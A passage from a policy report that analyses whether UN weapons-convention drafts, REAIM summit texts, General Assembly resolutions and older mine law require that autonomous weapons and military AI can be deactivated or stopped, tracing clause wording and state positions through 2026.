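The ICRC replies that other safeguards work without a communications link. Its *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* lists deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms among the controls on the weapon itself, separately from human supervision. A fail-safe could, for instance, shut a weapon down when it malfunctions or enters an environment it does not recognise. Limits on targets, area and time also apply even when the link is lost.

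The 2024 submission requires a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism in weapons that "do not allow" a person to intervene in time, but it is unclear whether this includes a munition that loses its radio link to jamming. If only the weapon's design counts, such a munition would not need the mechanism. A treaty could close this gap by requiring the mechanism in every mobile autonomous weapon, with or without a link. Even then, a jammed munition could attack the wrong radar before its timer ran out, and the protection of nearby civilians would depend on the limits its commander had set before launch.

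## The UN weapons convention: from the 2019 guiding principles to the 2026 text

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which meets under the UN weapons convention (the CCW), drafted the treaty elements that the ICRC commented on in August 2026. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, none of which mentions switching off a weapon. By December 2025 it had a draft clause that called for timely deactivation, built-in mechanisms that disable the weapon, or both. The group adopted its final report in September 2026 after a night of closed negotiations, and it is unclear whether the group kept the clause.

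The convention has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so a single objection can keep a clause out. They agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the expert group followed in 2017. The group's latest mandate, which the UN (2025) reproduces, was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Delegates therefore drafted clauses without agreeing whether these would go into a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines.

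### Eleven principles without an off switch

| 2019 principle | Subject | How it could bear on stopping a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons | Includes the existing duty to cancel or suspend some attacks |
| (b) | Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons | Someone may have to answer for a failure to stop |
| (c) | Human-machine interaction should ensure lawful use | An abort command is one form of interaction |
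| (d) | Accountability, including through a responsible chain of command and control | Commanders need some way to give effect to their orders |
| (e) | Legal review of new weapons | Reviewers could ask how late an operator can abort |
| (f) | Physical security, cyber security and proliferation | A secure link makes a stop command harder to block or fake |
| (g) | Risk assessment and mitigation, from design to deployment | An abort command would count as mitigation |
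| (h) | Using new technology to uphold the law | Could support weapons that abort their own unlawful attacks |
| (i) | Not treating the technology as if it were human | Little |
| (j) | Not hampering peaceful uses of autonomy | None |
| (k) | The CCW as an appropriate forum | None |

Principle (c) is the closest to a stopping provision, because a weapon that nobody can influence after launch may be hard to use lawfully. But under the principle, human-machine interaction can take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, so a state could rely on limits that a commander sets before launch, as British policy allows.

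Principle (g) covers the design stage, when engineers decide whether to fit a radio receiver. It does not specify the kind of mitigation, so a state might choose more testing or better training instead of a receiver. Principles (b) and (d) mainly concern who is accountable for an attack. Neither requires that anyone be able to recall a munition after launch, since a commander can be fully accountable for launching one that no one can recall.

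Another part of the 2019 report went a little further. In the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks on 1 September 2026, an American delegate said that paragraph 23(f) of the report included the idea that IHL could require people to intervene in a weapon's operation "to the extent feasible". The group had thus already discussed intervention in 2019, but did not make it a principle.

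### What "and/or" permits

From November 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, issued a series of drafts called the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from November 2024 and from March, May and September 2025. In the version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the stopping clause is in paragraph 7D of the third part, Box III. Under this clause, states should make it possible to deactivate autonomous weapons "in a timely manner", "and/or" build in a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization.

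The words "and/or" give a state three ways to comply:

- it can make sure that timely deactivation is possible, without any built-in mechanism;
- it can provide both;
- it can fit a built-in mechanism and provide no way to deactivate the weapon before the mechanism acts.

A loitering munition with no radio link and a nine-hour self-destruct timer would comply with the third option, even though nobody could stop it if it dived at a weather radar after 30 minutes. The word "timely" applies only to deactivation, so the army can set the timer for any length of time.

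The ICRC's 2024 proposal also combined deactivation with built-in mechanisms, but it required the mechanism when a weapon did not let a person intervene in time. The December clause has no such condition, so a state can choose the mechanism simply because it is cheaper. A timer still works when an enemy jams the radio link, but that is a better reason to add a timer to an abort command than to replace the command with one.

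The clause also does not specify who or what deactivates the system. It could be an operator, a commander or separate software.

The clause uses "should" and gives one of several measures that states can use, "inter alia" (among others). A later paragraph is firmer and states that designers, developers and users "must" take the measures into account. A design team would therefore have to consider a way of stopping the weapon, but could reject it. The whole text was also provisional, since its opening lines state that no part has reached consensus until all of it has.

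Other measures in the same list would reduce the harm from a weapon that nobody can stop. States should limit the weapon's targets, duration and area, and the number of attacks it can carry out on its own. If a munition carrying several small bombs could make only one attack before needing new authorisation, it might hit one weather radar by mistake but could not then hit four more. The weapon should also not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention.

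### The older rules on mines and torpedoes

The built-in mechanisms in the December clause come from the law on mines. Navies faced the same problem before AI, because a mine that broke loose from its anchor could sink a passenger ship they never meant to attack. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines therefore required certain weapons to become harmless. Amended Protocol II, a 1996 treaty under the CCW, applied the idea to land mines and set numerical standards.

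| Weapon | What the law requires | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mine (1907) | Becomes harmless after the person who laid it loses control of it | One hour at most |
| Anchored contact mine (1907) | Becomes harmless if it breaks loose | As soon as it breaks loose |
| Torpedo (1907) | Becomes harmless if it misses | When it has missed |
| Anti-personnel mine delivered from a distance, for example by aircraft or artillery (1996) | Destroys itself, with self-deactivation as a back-up | No more than 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days; no more than 1 in 1,000 still work after 120 days |
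| Other mines delivered from a distance, such as anti-vehicle mines (1996) | "To the extent feasible", destroys or neutralizes itself, with self-deactivation as a back-up | When the mine no longer serves its military purpose |

If an army scattered 10,000 anti-personnel mines from the air, the standard would allow up to 1,000 to remain after 30 days and up to 10 to still work after 120 days. If 1,000 did fail to destroy themselves, the back-up would have to disable at least 990. The rule for anti-vehicle mines has no such figures and applies only as far as feasible.

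Amended Protocol II also defines the three mechanisms, which the rolling text does not. A self-destruction mechanism destroys the munition automatically. A self-neutralization mechanism makes it inoperable without destroying it. Self-deactivation happens when an essential part of the munition, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted.

That last definition suits a landmine better than a drone. Every electric drone eventually runs out of battery, so a manufacturer might claim that any such drone deactivates itself and already complies with the December clause. The claim would fail if the warhead could still explode after a crash, because the munition would not be inoperable, or if someone could recharge the drone's battery. But if the fuze ran on a battery that nobody could recharge, the manufacturer would have a fairly strong case, even though the crew could not stop an attack.

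The 1907 rule on unanchored mines would be stricter in one important way, because its hour starts when the person who laid the mine loses control of it. Under a similar rule for loitering munitions, the hour would start when the radio link failed, so a nine-hour munition that lost contact after 30 minutes would have to become harmless within the next hour. This would also cover jamming, which the ICRC's proposal left unclear. An hour would still leave time for an attack, since such a weapon can find a target within minutes.

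Like the ICRC's fallback, the mine rules mostly protect people who come across a weapon later, such as sailors in a shipping lane or farmers returning to a field.

### Three versions of the stopping clause

The group's draft final report followed on 7 July 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the September session, paragraph 36 of the draft listed the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" a weapon among the components of human judgement and control. The draft no longer included a limit on the kinds of targets the weapons could attack, and the ICRC asked the group to restore it.

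By the time the group discussed these measures on 1 September, the chair had moved them to paragraph 38. The Emirati delegate described the stopping clause, 38(d), as saying that the weapons "can be deactivated or neutralized in a timely manner". This was shorter than the December version and stricter in one respect. "Timely" now seemed to apply to both deactivation and neutralization, so a state would have had more trouble defending a nine-hour timer as the only safeguard. But a weapon can be neutralized from outside, so an army might have argued that shooting down its own drone was enough.

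The United Arab Emirates called the clause an important operational guarantee, and Ecuador and Sri Lanka also supported it. Ukraine defended a point in paragraph 38, apparently this clause, saying it had parallels in the Hague conventions of 1907.

The United States objected to "timely", arguing that IHL does not set abstract time limits on how weapons operate. Its delegate proposed wording, based on the anti-vehicle mine rule, that would have states take measures, as far as feasible, to neutralize or deactivate a weapon "when it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated". The ICRC had borrowed the same idea in 2024, but only as a back-up. As the main duty, it would do little to protect the people near the weather radar, because a munition that dives at the wrong target 30 minutes into its search still has a military purpose.

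The American delegation seems to have recognised this gap, since it also proposed a separate clause on measures "to the extent feasible to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement". The delegation was responding to Ireland and others, who worried about how much time could pass between a human decision and a strike. The clause is in some ways better than the chair's wording, because it covers steering a weapon away as well as switching it off and closely follows the existing duty to cancel or suspend attacks.

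The proposal's weakness is the word "feasible". The American delegate listed three measures that IHL always requires: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and limits on civilian harm. The delegate left out measures for deactivating a weapon or intervening in its operation because they are "at times not feasible". Intervention is not feasible when a missile is seconds from impact, but a manufacturer can also make it infeasible by building the weapon without a radio link, and the proposal did not rule this out.

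China proposed moving the question to the design stage, so that "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities should be incorporated as needed" when states develop these weapons. The delegate pointed out that some small autonomous weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. Settling the matter during design is sensible, as in Japan's reviews, but "as needed" would let each developer decide that none was needed. The proposal is also much weaker than China's 2022 paper, in which people could suspend an acceptable weapon at any time.

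Delegations also disagreed about whether paragraph 38 listed requirements or suggestions. The ICRC argued that all the measures were necessary and already flexible. It read "can" in the stopping clause to mean that users must be able to deactivate a weapon, not that they must always do so. Israel wanted the paragraph to begin by saying that measures "can include, where appropriate, the following", while Canada and Australia did not accept that every measure applied every time. Pakistan replied that states should not treat the list as a menu.

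Norway praised the chair's introduction as "quite clever" for making the measures neither mandatory nor optional. This wording kept the talks going, but it would let two governments endorse the same clause and disagree about whether their weapons need an abort command. Switzerland thought the group had cut the list of measures considerably, "perhaps already too much".

### "Human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement"?

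The December text required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September the chair reversed the order to "control and human judgment", so "human" now describes only the judgement.

Israel supported the change, saying the old phrase might suggest that people must control the weapon continuously. In its view, people can exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon. Britain argued that human control is only one of the controls needed to comply with the law. Portugal and Norway wanted to keep control explicitly human, and Belgium pointed out that the old wording was already a retreat from "meaningful human control", which it and many others had originally wanted.

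Pakistan gave the most concrete account of what control means. Its delegate said that humans set the area, duration and target profile, and "retain the ability to deactivate". The delegate argued that only humans can do these things, so a text that mentioned control without "human" could be read to mean that "a machine could control itself". Under Pakistan's definition, a weapon that no one can stop lacks part of the control the text requires, even if the separate clause on deactivation is changed or dropped.

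If a machine can supply the control, a weapon's own software might be enough to stop it. Finland's delegate made a version of this argument, saying that every weapon has a point after which people cannot abort the attack, but that software on board an autonomous weapon could still abort it at any point. Such software, like MinAI, the ethical software in the Australian report, could prevent only the mistakes its designers had anticipated.

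The second sentence of paragraph 36 was more disputed than the word order. In the chair's version, people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from an attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with IHL. Pakistan objected that a commander could satisfy the paragraph by making this determination in good faith before launch, even if people had little or no power over the weapon afterwards. Norway agreed that a decision before activation would not always be enough, because the duty to take constant care to spare civilians requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

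Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon is operating. The proposal does not mention deactivation, but it would have been a stronger stopping provision than 38(d). Under it, a commander who learned that a radar was civilian would need some way to act on that information while the munition was in the air.

Singapore considered this impossible to apply. Air-defence systems face threats that arrive within seconds, so a person has no time to intervene meaningfully. Finland also opposed the words "throughout the operation of the system", because they could be taken to mean that an operator must be able to intervene at any moment.

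Norway offered the most convincing answer. It read the Irish wording as requiring that a person be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires that judgement, rather than control the weapon constantly. For an air-defence gun, the important judgement may come before the crew switches it on. For a munition that circles for hours, the law may require new judgements during the flight, and on Norway's reading its commander would then need a working link or some other means of acting on them.

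### The last two days

On the morning of 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to the UN transcript, he said he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons, and moved the measures on human control to paragraph 37. He did not mention any change to the text on deactivation. South Korea and Canada were ready to accept the draft as it stood, while Switzerland called it a "minimum substantive basis". The United States thought it provided a sound framework but wanted to correct how it described the law. Russia also wanted further changes.

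The next day, before adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood paragraph 25, which describes the weapons that the text covers. Whether a weapon is covered depends on what it can do, not on what its makers designed it to do. A munition that can attack without an operator's help would therefore be covered even if its makers had intended a crew to approve each strike. But if the personnel planning an attack pick out a "specific group of targets", such as one particular formation, a weapon sent against that group seems to fall outside the description. The stopping clause would then not apply, even though a bus might drive into the formation before the weapon arrived.

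According to another UN transcript, the chair then "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device for continuing past a deadline while formally keeping the same date. The delegates moved to a different room for the evening. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, describes nearly 15 hours of revisions by American and Russian diplomats on the final day. The organisers had switched off the cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number for many other countries.

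The group finished in the early hours of 5 September, though the official adoption date is 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the following day that the text was not yet public. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, now lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

### Did the clause survive?

Published accounts of the final report focus on what was removed from earlier drafts. Human Rights Watch says the report no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and that it refers only to IHL where earlier drafts referred to all international law. IANS reports that the United States and Russia removed a provision for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. By 1 September, the chair's proposals no longer limited the number of attacks a weapon could make on its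 own, and Nigeria and Norway tried to restore that limit.

Neither account mentions deactivation, which is weak evidence that some version of the clause survived. Human Rights Watch had asked states on 1 September to keep the clause and would probably have objected if they had dropped it, but its list of losses may be incomplete. The clause could also have survived in the American or Chinese wording, either of which would change its meaning a good deal.

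In a statement on 4 September, Turkey referred to paragraph 36(d) in connection with mission parameters, which had been in 38(c) three days earlier. The chair had split an earlier measure in two, which moved the later ones down by a letter. If the deactivation clause still comes directly after mission parameters, it would now be paragraph 36(e). This is an inference from the order of the drafts and does not establish that the clause is there.

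The loss of "design and development" matters for stopping these systems even if the clause survived, because an abort command is easiest to include during design. The December text required designers to take the measures into account. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must still review the legality of new weapons, and they could consider then whether a weapon can be stopped.

### Turkey's understandings

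Turkey agreed to join the consensus on conditions that it asked to have recorded and published on the convention's website. The chair agreed. Five of its understandings could affect a stopping clause:

- the elements do not create new legal obligations or alter existing ones;
- where the text uses "must", it applies to each state only as far as that state's existing obligations go;
- references to "control and human judgment" set no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant, direct human control;
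- the paragraph on mission parameters allows autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised, including self-protection and navigation;
- the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty on these weapons.

Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, added that accepting the text did not mean accepting that its "must" clauses reflect customary law. On this view, even a clearly worded duty to provide an abort command would bind Turkey only if another rule already imposed it. This matters in practice because Turkey makes the Kargu-2, one of the loitering munitions that the French ethics committee member listed as possible SALIA.

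These understandings do not bind other states, but they show how a government can join a consensus on human control while keeping its freedom to design weapons as it likes. Turkey's statement also lists six paragraphs that use "must", and paragraph 36 is not among them. Turkey did not present the list as complete, but the omission is slight evidence that the measures on human control remained more weakly worded than the prohibitions.

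Turkey's phrase also indicates that the chair's reversed word order remained until at least the final evening. The final wording was therefore probably a weaker basis than the December draft for Pakistan's argument that control must include a human power to deactivate.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The expert group could only recommend next steps to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and had the authority to decide. By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members, but the convention's decisions require consensus.

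Two timetables for a treaty were proposed before the conference. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that seven countries from different regions wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of that period. A protocol would be a treaty attached to the convention, like the one on mines, and would bind the states that joined it.

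Diplomats at the conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). They instead extended the expert group's work on drafting an instrument until 2028, and left the group to recommend whether it should be legally binding (日本時事新聞, 2026, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*).

The wording and legal force of the stopping provisions therefore remain undecided. Over two more years of talks, supporters of a firm clause could restore "timely", replace "and/or" with "and", or add a time limit like the hour in the 1907 convention, while opponents could add "feasible" or "as needed". If the group continues to work by consensus, a government that does not want a duty to build weapons that people can stop can block the clause or a recommendation to make it binding.

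## The REAIM summits and UN General Assembly resolutions

None of the three outcomes of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) calls for the ability to halt, disengage, deactivate or override a system, or for systems that fail safely. Neither does the UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. A single government can keep a stopping clause out of the Geneva text because the expert group works by consensus, but it cannot do so in these two forums. The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by vote, and each state may endorse or ignore a summit outcome. Both forums also deal with military AI in general, including the decision-support software that the Geneva talks leave aside, so a stopping provision from either could have been unusually broad.

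### What the three summit texts contain

The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first REAIM summit, which brought together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Each summit so far has produced a non-binding text: the Call to Action in The Hague (REAIM, 2023), the Blueprint for Action in Seoul (REAIM, 2024), and the Pathways to Action in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

| Subject | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
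|---|---|---|---|
| People's role | Humans "remain responsible and accountable for decisions" | "Appropriate human involvement", including measures on control over the use of force | Decision-support software should "support, not replace" human judgement |
| Faults | "appropriate safeguards and human oversight" | Safeguards against "malfunctions or unintended consequences" | Risk assessments, with attention to "unanticipated, emergent behaviours" |
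| Systems in use | Close attention to all stages, including use | "Continuous monitoring processes", as a subject for further talks | Monitoring and incident reporting |
| End of use | No clause | No clause | Responsible planning up to "decommissioning" |
| Nuclear weapons | No clause | Human control over actions critical to decisions on their use | No clause |
| Stopping a system | No clause | No clause | No clause |

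The closest passage in the Call to Action, on safeguards and oversight, adds that people face "constraints in time and capacities". If targeting software proposes 120 targets an hour and two officers split the checking, each has one minute per target, which is little time to notice that a supposed command post is a school. The passage does not specify a remedy, so a government could slow the software down, which would give its officers a better chance of stopping a bad strike, or it could hand the checking to another program.

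The United States presented the first, stricter version of the Political Declaration at the summit on the same day, so a model for a stopping clause was available.

The Blueprint's clause on safeguards covers about half of the American and NATO principle of governability. It addresses reducing the risk of malfunctions, but not what people should be able to do when a system malfunctions anyway. The clause on human involvement is looser still and calls only for "appropriate measures that relate to human judgement and control". A commander's choice of search area before launch could be enough to satisfy it. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which helped to host the third summit, credits the Blueprint with "meaningful human control", but that phrase does not appear in the text.

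The Pathways to Action list "loss of control" as a risk but include no measure for regaining control. Decommissioning means retiring a system at the end of its life, not suspending one that has started to behave in unintended ways. Two other clauses are more useful. One links each system to "defined use cases" for which it has been tested, which makes unintended behaviour easier to recognise. The other invites companies to deal early with design problems in user interfaces, which include stop buttons. A government that wanted abort commands could cite this clause to its suppliers, though a supplier could satisfy it by improving another part of the interface, such as the map display.

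Suppose a headquarters uses software that ranks buildings by how likely they are to contain weapons. After an update, it begins to rank pharmacies highly because vans deliver to them at night. An army that followed the Pathways would have trained the officers who read the list, left the judgement to them, kept its risk assessment up to date and set up a way to report such errors. These measures would help, but the army would still have to work out for itself who may switch the software off, whether units must discard the lists they already have, and how staff should find targets in the meantime. The British directive at least requires the armed forces to take such a system out of use.

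### Fewer endorsements in 2026

Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reports that 57 states supported the Call to Action, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. GC REAIM's later *Responsible by Design* (2025) reports 58 supporting states for the Call and 63 for the Blueprint.

The Pathways have attracted fewer supporters. Reuters counted 35 among the 85 states that attended the 2026 summit. Later that month, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research school, gave the number as 40, and HCSS (2026), a Dutch institute that took part, gave it as "more than 40". Late signatures probably explain the difference. China endorsed only the first of the three texts and the United States only the first two, so the Pathways are the first without either country's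 endorsement.

The RSIS commentary links the decline to the summit's delay and to politics. The organisers had planned the summit for the second half of 2025, and by the time it met, the United States was at odds with China, and with Europe over Greenland, Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. RSIS considers it misleading to blame competition from the General Assembly, as some observers did when the Assembly had begun to pass its own resolutions on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored those resolutions too, and meant them to bring ideas from the summits to more states.

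If the drafters left a stopping clause out of the Pathways to attract signatures, it did not work in 2026. The Political Declaration mentions deactivation, though only as an example, and had 58 endorsers by December 2024. The comparison is rough because the United States led the work on the Declaration and did not endorse the Pathways, but it suggests that support for these texts depends more on relations between governments than on whether the texts mention switching systems off.

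### The Global Commission's recommendations

At the first summit, the Dutch foreign ministry launched a Global Commission on REAIM, with members from AI research, law, ethics and military strategy. Its September 2025 report promotes "responsibility by design", the idea that developers should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start. The commission's three guiding principles and five core recommendations do not include the ability to stop a system, although an abort command would fit naturally under this idea.

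The second principle comes closest to a provision for stopping AI systems. It requires engineers to design AI so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". This is firmer than anything in the summit texts because it is a requirement for design, although responsibility is not a component that engineers can build into a system.

One recommendation is that states "identify key intervention points". In context, these seem to be stages in a system's life, from first concept to retirement, at which governments can encourage companies to act responsibly, rather than the last moments at which a crew can abort an attack.

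States took up only part of this advice. According to RSIS, the Pathways generally reflect the three principles but only two of the five core recommendations: one on law and ethics, the other on national policies that guarantee human responsibility. They omit a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent international dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS thinks states were wary of paying for new bodies. The expert network might have helped with stopping systems, since the commission wanted it to maintain shared records and pass on lessons from military AI. Those records could have included how often and why abort commands fail.

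### The General Assembly on autonomous weapons

Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to the Assembly's First Committee, in which every member state has a vote. The figures below are votes for, votes against and abstentions, where all three are available.

| Resolution | Subject | Vote | Main practical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | Autonomous weapons | 152 in favour | A report by the Secretary-General |
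| 79/62 (2024) | Autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 | Informal talks in New York in 2025 |
| 79/239 (2024) | Military AI | 165–2–6 in committee | A request for states' views |
| 80/57 (2025) | Autonomous weapons | 156–5–8 in committee | A call to finish the Geneva text |
| 80/58 (2025) | Military AI | The United States and Russia opposed it | Three days of talks planned for 2026 |
| 80/23 (2025) | AI and nuclear weapons | No nuclear-armed state in favour | A call for human control |

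Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, says a cross-regional group of states drafted the first resolution. According to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, support then grew from 152 votes to 166. The University of Padua Human Rights Centre lists Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the three opponents in 2024. China, India, Israel, Turkey, Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states were among those that abstained. The last five belong to NATO and had already accepted its principle that people must be able to act when a system misbehaves, so they probably did not abstain because they disliked stopping provisions.

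The 2024 resolution led to a meeting in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, which officials from 96 countries attended, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). The meeting let states discuss autonomous weapons outside Geneva, where a handful of military powers had repeatedly used the consensus rule to block treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024).

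The next resolution, 80/57 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025), returned the drafting to Geneva by calling on the parties to the weapons convention to work towards completing their draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". It also praised the chair's rolling text as "a significant milestone". The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025, seventeen days before the chair's draft with the "and/or" clause. A vote for the resolution was therefore support for the Geneva process, and at most very indirect support for a stopping clause.

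The resolution stresses "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force", so that someone is responsible and states comply with the law. It does not describe this role, so limits set before launch could again be enough to satisfy it. The resolution also reaffirms the existing legal rule that nobody may use a weapon if its use cannot comply with IHL. This rule applies whether or not the weapon has an off switch.

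The First Committee voted 161–3–13 (for, against, abstaining) in 2024, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, and 156–5–8 in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Support recovered to 163 states in autumn 2026, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such majorities have had limited influence in Geneva. Weeks after the 2026 vote, Russia's opposition weakened the outcome of the convention's review conference, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

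### The resolutions on military AI

The Dutch and South Korean resolutions could have addressed military AI systems that the Geneva talks cannot. In 2024, according to the United Nations, the sponsors wanted the Secretary-General to collect states' views specifically on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. These areas include targeting software, intelligence analysis and cyber operations, where it is often easy to provide a way to switch a system off because no weapon is in flight.

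The draft asked states themselves only to cooperate voluntarily, share good practices and help developing countries catch up. The 2025 resolution urges them to address "opportunities and challenges" at national, regional and global levels, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A state could follow this advice without examining whether its own targeting software has an off switch or who may use it.

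The Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI, A/80/78, includes contributions from states. Governments can raise deactivation in such contributions, as Russia did in its 2024 submission on autonomous weapons, but a contribution commits no other government and is usually just a statement of views. The Pathways to Action only "note" the 2025 report and its contributions.

Presenting the 2025 resolution in the First Committee, the Dutch delegate said it was essential for states to remain "engaged, cooperative and forward looking", according to a United Nations transcript. Sponsors who mainly want to keep governments talking have little reason to include a demand on weapon design. Even so, they lost American support. In the 2024 committee vote, only North Korea and Russia voted against, and the United States was not among the six abstainers, but in 2025 it joined the opponents. RSIS reports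 that the new resolution provided for a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026. It is unclear whether this exchange dealt with stopping systems, or whether the Assembly voted on another military AI resolution that autumn.

A vote against these resolutions is weak evidence of a state's position on off switches. Russia voted against the main resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI in 2024, although it has called for the ability to deactivate weapons in its own papers.

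### Human control over nuclear weapons

These forums have been most specific about human control when addressing nuclear weapons. The Blueprint calls it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use them. The clause covers not only any system that could carry out a launch order but also, through the word "informing", AI that analyses warnings of an attack.

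If warning software reports ten incoming missiles when there are none, human control means that officers can question the report and leaders can refuse to launch. They can then stop an attack before it begins, which matters because nobody can recall an ordinary ballistic missile after launch. Human control in this sense does not give anyone the ability to deactivate the software, which might go on sending false warnings to other commanders. But switching it off could be dangerous if that left the country unable to detect a real attack. It might be safer to keep it running, mark its output as unreliable and check every warning against radar.

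This form of control is also hard to extend to other weapons. A nuclear launch is a single decision that governments reserve for very few people, whereas an army may carry out hundreds of drone strikes a day.

In 2025 Mexico and other states proposed a separate resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, which became resolution 80/23. NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that the resolution's sponsors worried that technical faults in AI could lead to accidental nuclear use. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

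The Global Commission had made a related proposal that September, but the Pathways to Action do not mention nuclear weapons. RSIS finds this unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. This is probably right about binding conditions, which the commission's main recommendation called for. But it does not explain why the Pathways also lack the Blueprint's milder wording, which the United States had endorsed. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the same idea in November 2024. A change of government in Washington and the poor state of diplomacy in early 2026 may have mattered as much as any settled objection.

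### Why no stopping clause?

The simplest explanation is that these texts are so broad that one sentence would have to suit a payroll program, a missile defence system and a chatbot that summarises intelligence. That is difficult, but NATO's principle is just as broad and still requires the ability to respond when a system behaves in unintended ways. The Netherlands, which launched the REAIM process, had accepted that principle as a NATO member in 2021. South Korea, its partner in REAIM, endorsed the Political Declaration.

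Another possible reason is that the drafters were leaving the subject to the Geneva group. The Blueprint is expressly "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere, and resolution 80/57 leaves the drafting to that group. This explains fairly well why there is no clause on autonomous weapons, but not why there is none on decision-support software, which the group does not cover.

Governments also feared losing an advantage. The Call to Action warns that failure to adopt AI in time "may result in a military disadvantage", though it also warns against adopting AI too early. The Blueprint adds that work on responsible AI should not hamper innovation, and asks for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" to governance. A state worried about this might accept human responsibility more readily than an abort command. Human responsibility doesn't require the state to change its designs, while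 an abort command needs a radio link that an enemy could detect or jam. This reason is strongest for weapons, since an off switch for office and planning software brings hardly any military disadvantage.

The most convincing explanation is that the summits left practical measures to national policy. The Call invites states to write their own frameworks and principles, and the Blueprint stresses the importance of doing so. This changes little for the United States or Britain, which already have detailed directives. A country just starting to write a policy gets less help, because it could copy the main points of all three summit texts without asking whether anyone can stop its systems. A sentence modelled on NATO's would have prompted that question, but it is unclear whether any delegation proposed one.

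The next attempt may come from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that UNIDIR planned to launch a forum on military AI on 22 October 2026, as part of a centre with funding from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, warned that as AI spreads into early warning and reconnaissance, it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control". This is a problem for any stopping provision, because operators who cannot tell when they are losing control will not know when to switch the system off.

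Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. UNIDIR is also preparing voluntary guidelines for companies. These might be a better place for a stopping clause than another summit text, because companies often decide whether a drone has a receiver for an abort command long before a government buys it. Companies could ignore the guidelines unless their customers made compliance a condition of purchase.

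## Which systems the stopping provisions reach

A stopping provision is useful only if it covers the system that has gone wrong and someone has a practical way to stop it. Three hypothetical cases show how much coverage and the means of stopping vary: a loitering munition that loses its data link, software that begins to recommend the wrong targets, and an air-defence network that fires faster than its crew can follow. The table shows which texts apply to each case.

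| Text | Loitering munition | Target-recommendation software | Air-defence network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I | Yes | Only to attacks that people base on it | Yes |
| American and NATO principles, Political Declaration | Yes, if it uses AI | Yes | Yes, if it uses AI |
| Pentagon weapons directive | Yes | Not if it stands alone | Yes, though some supervised defences skip the senior review |
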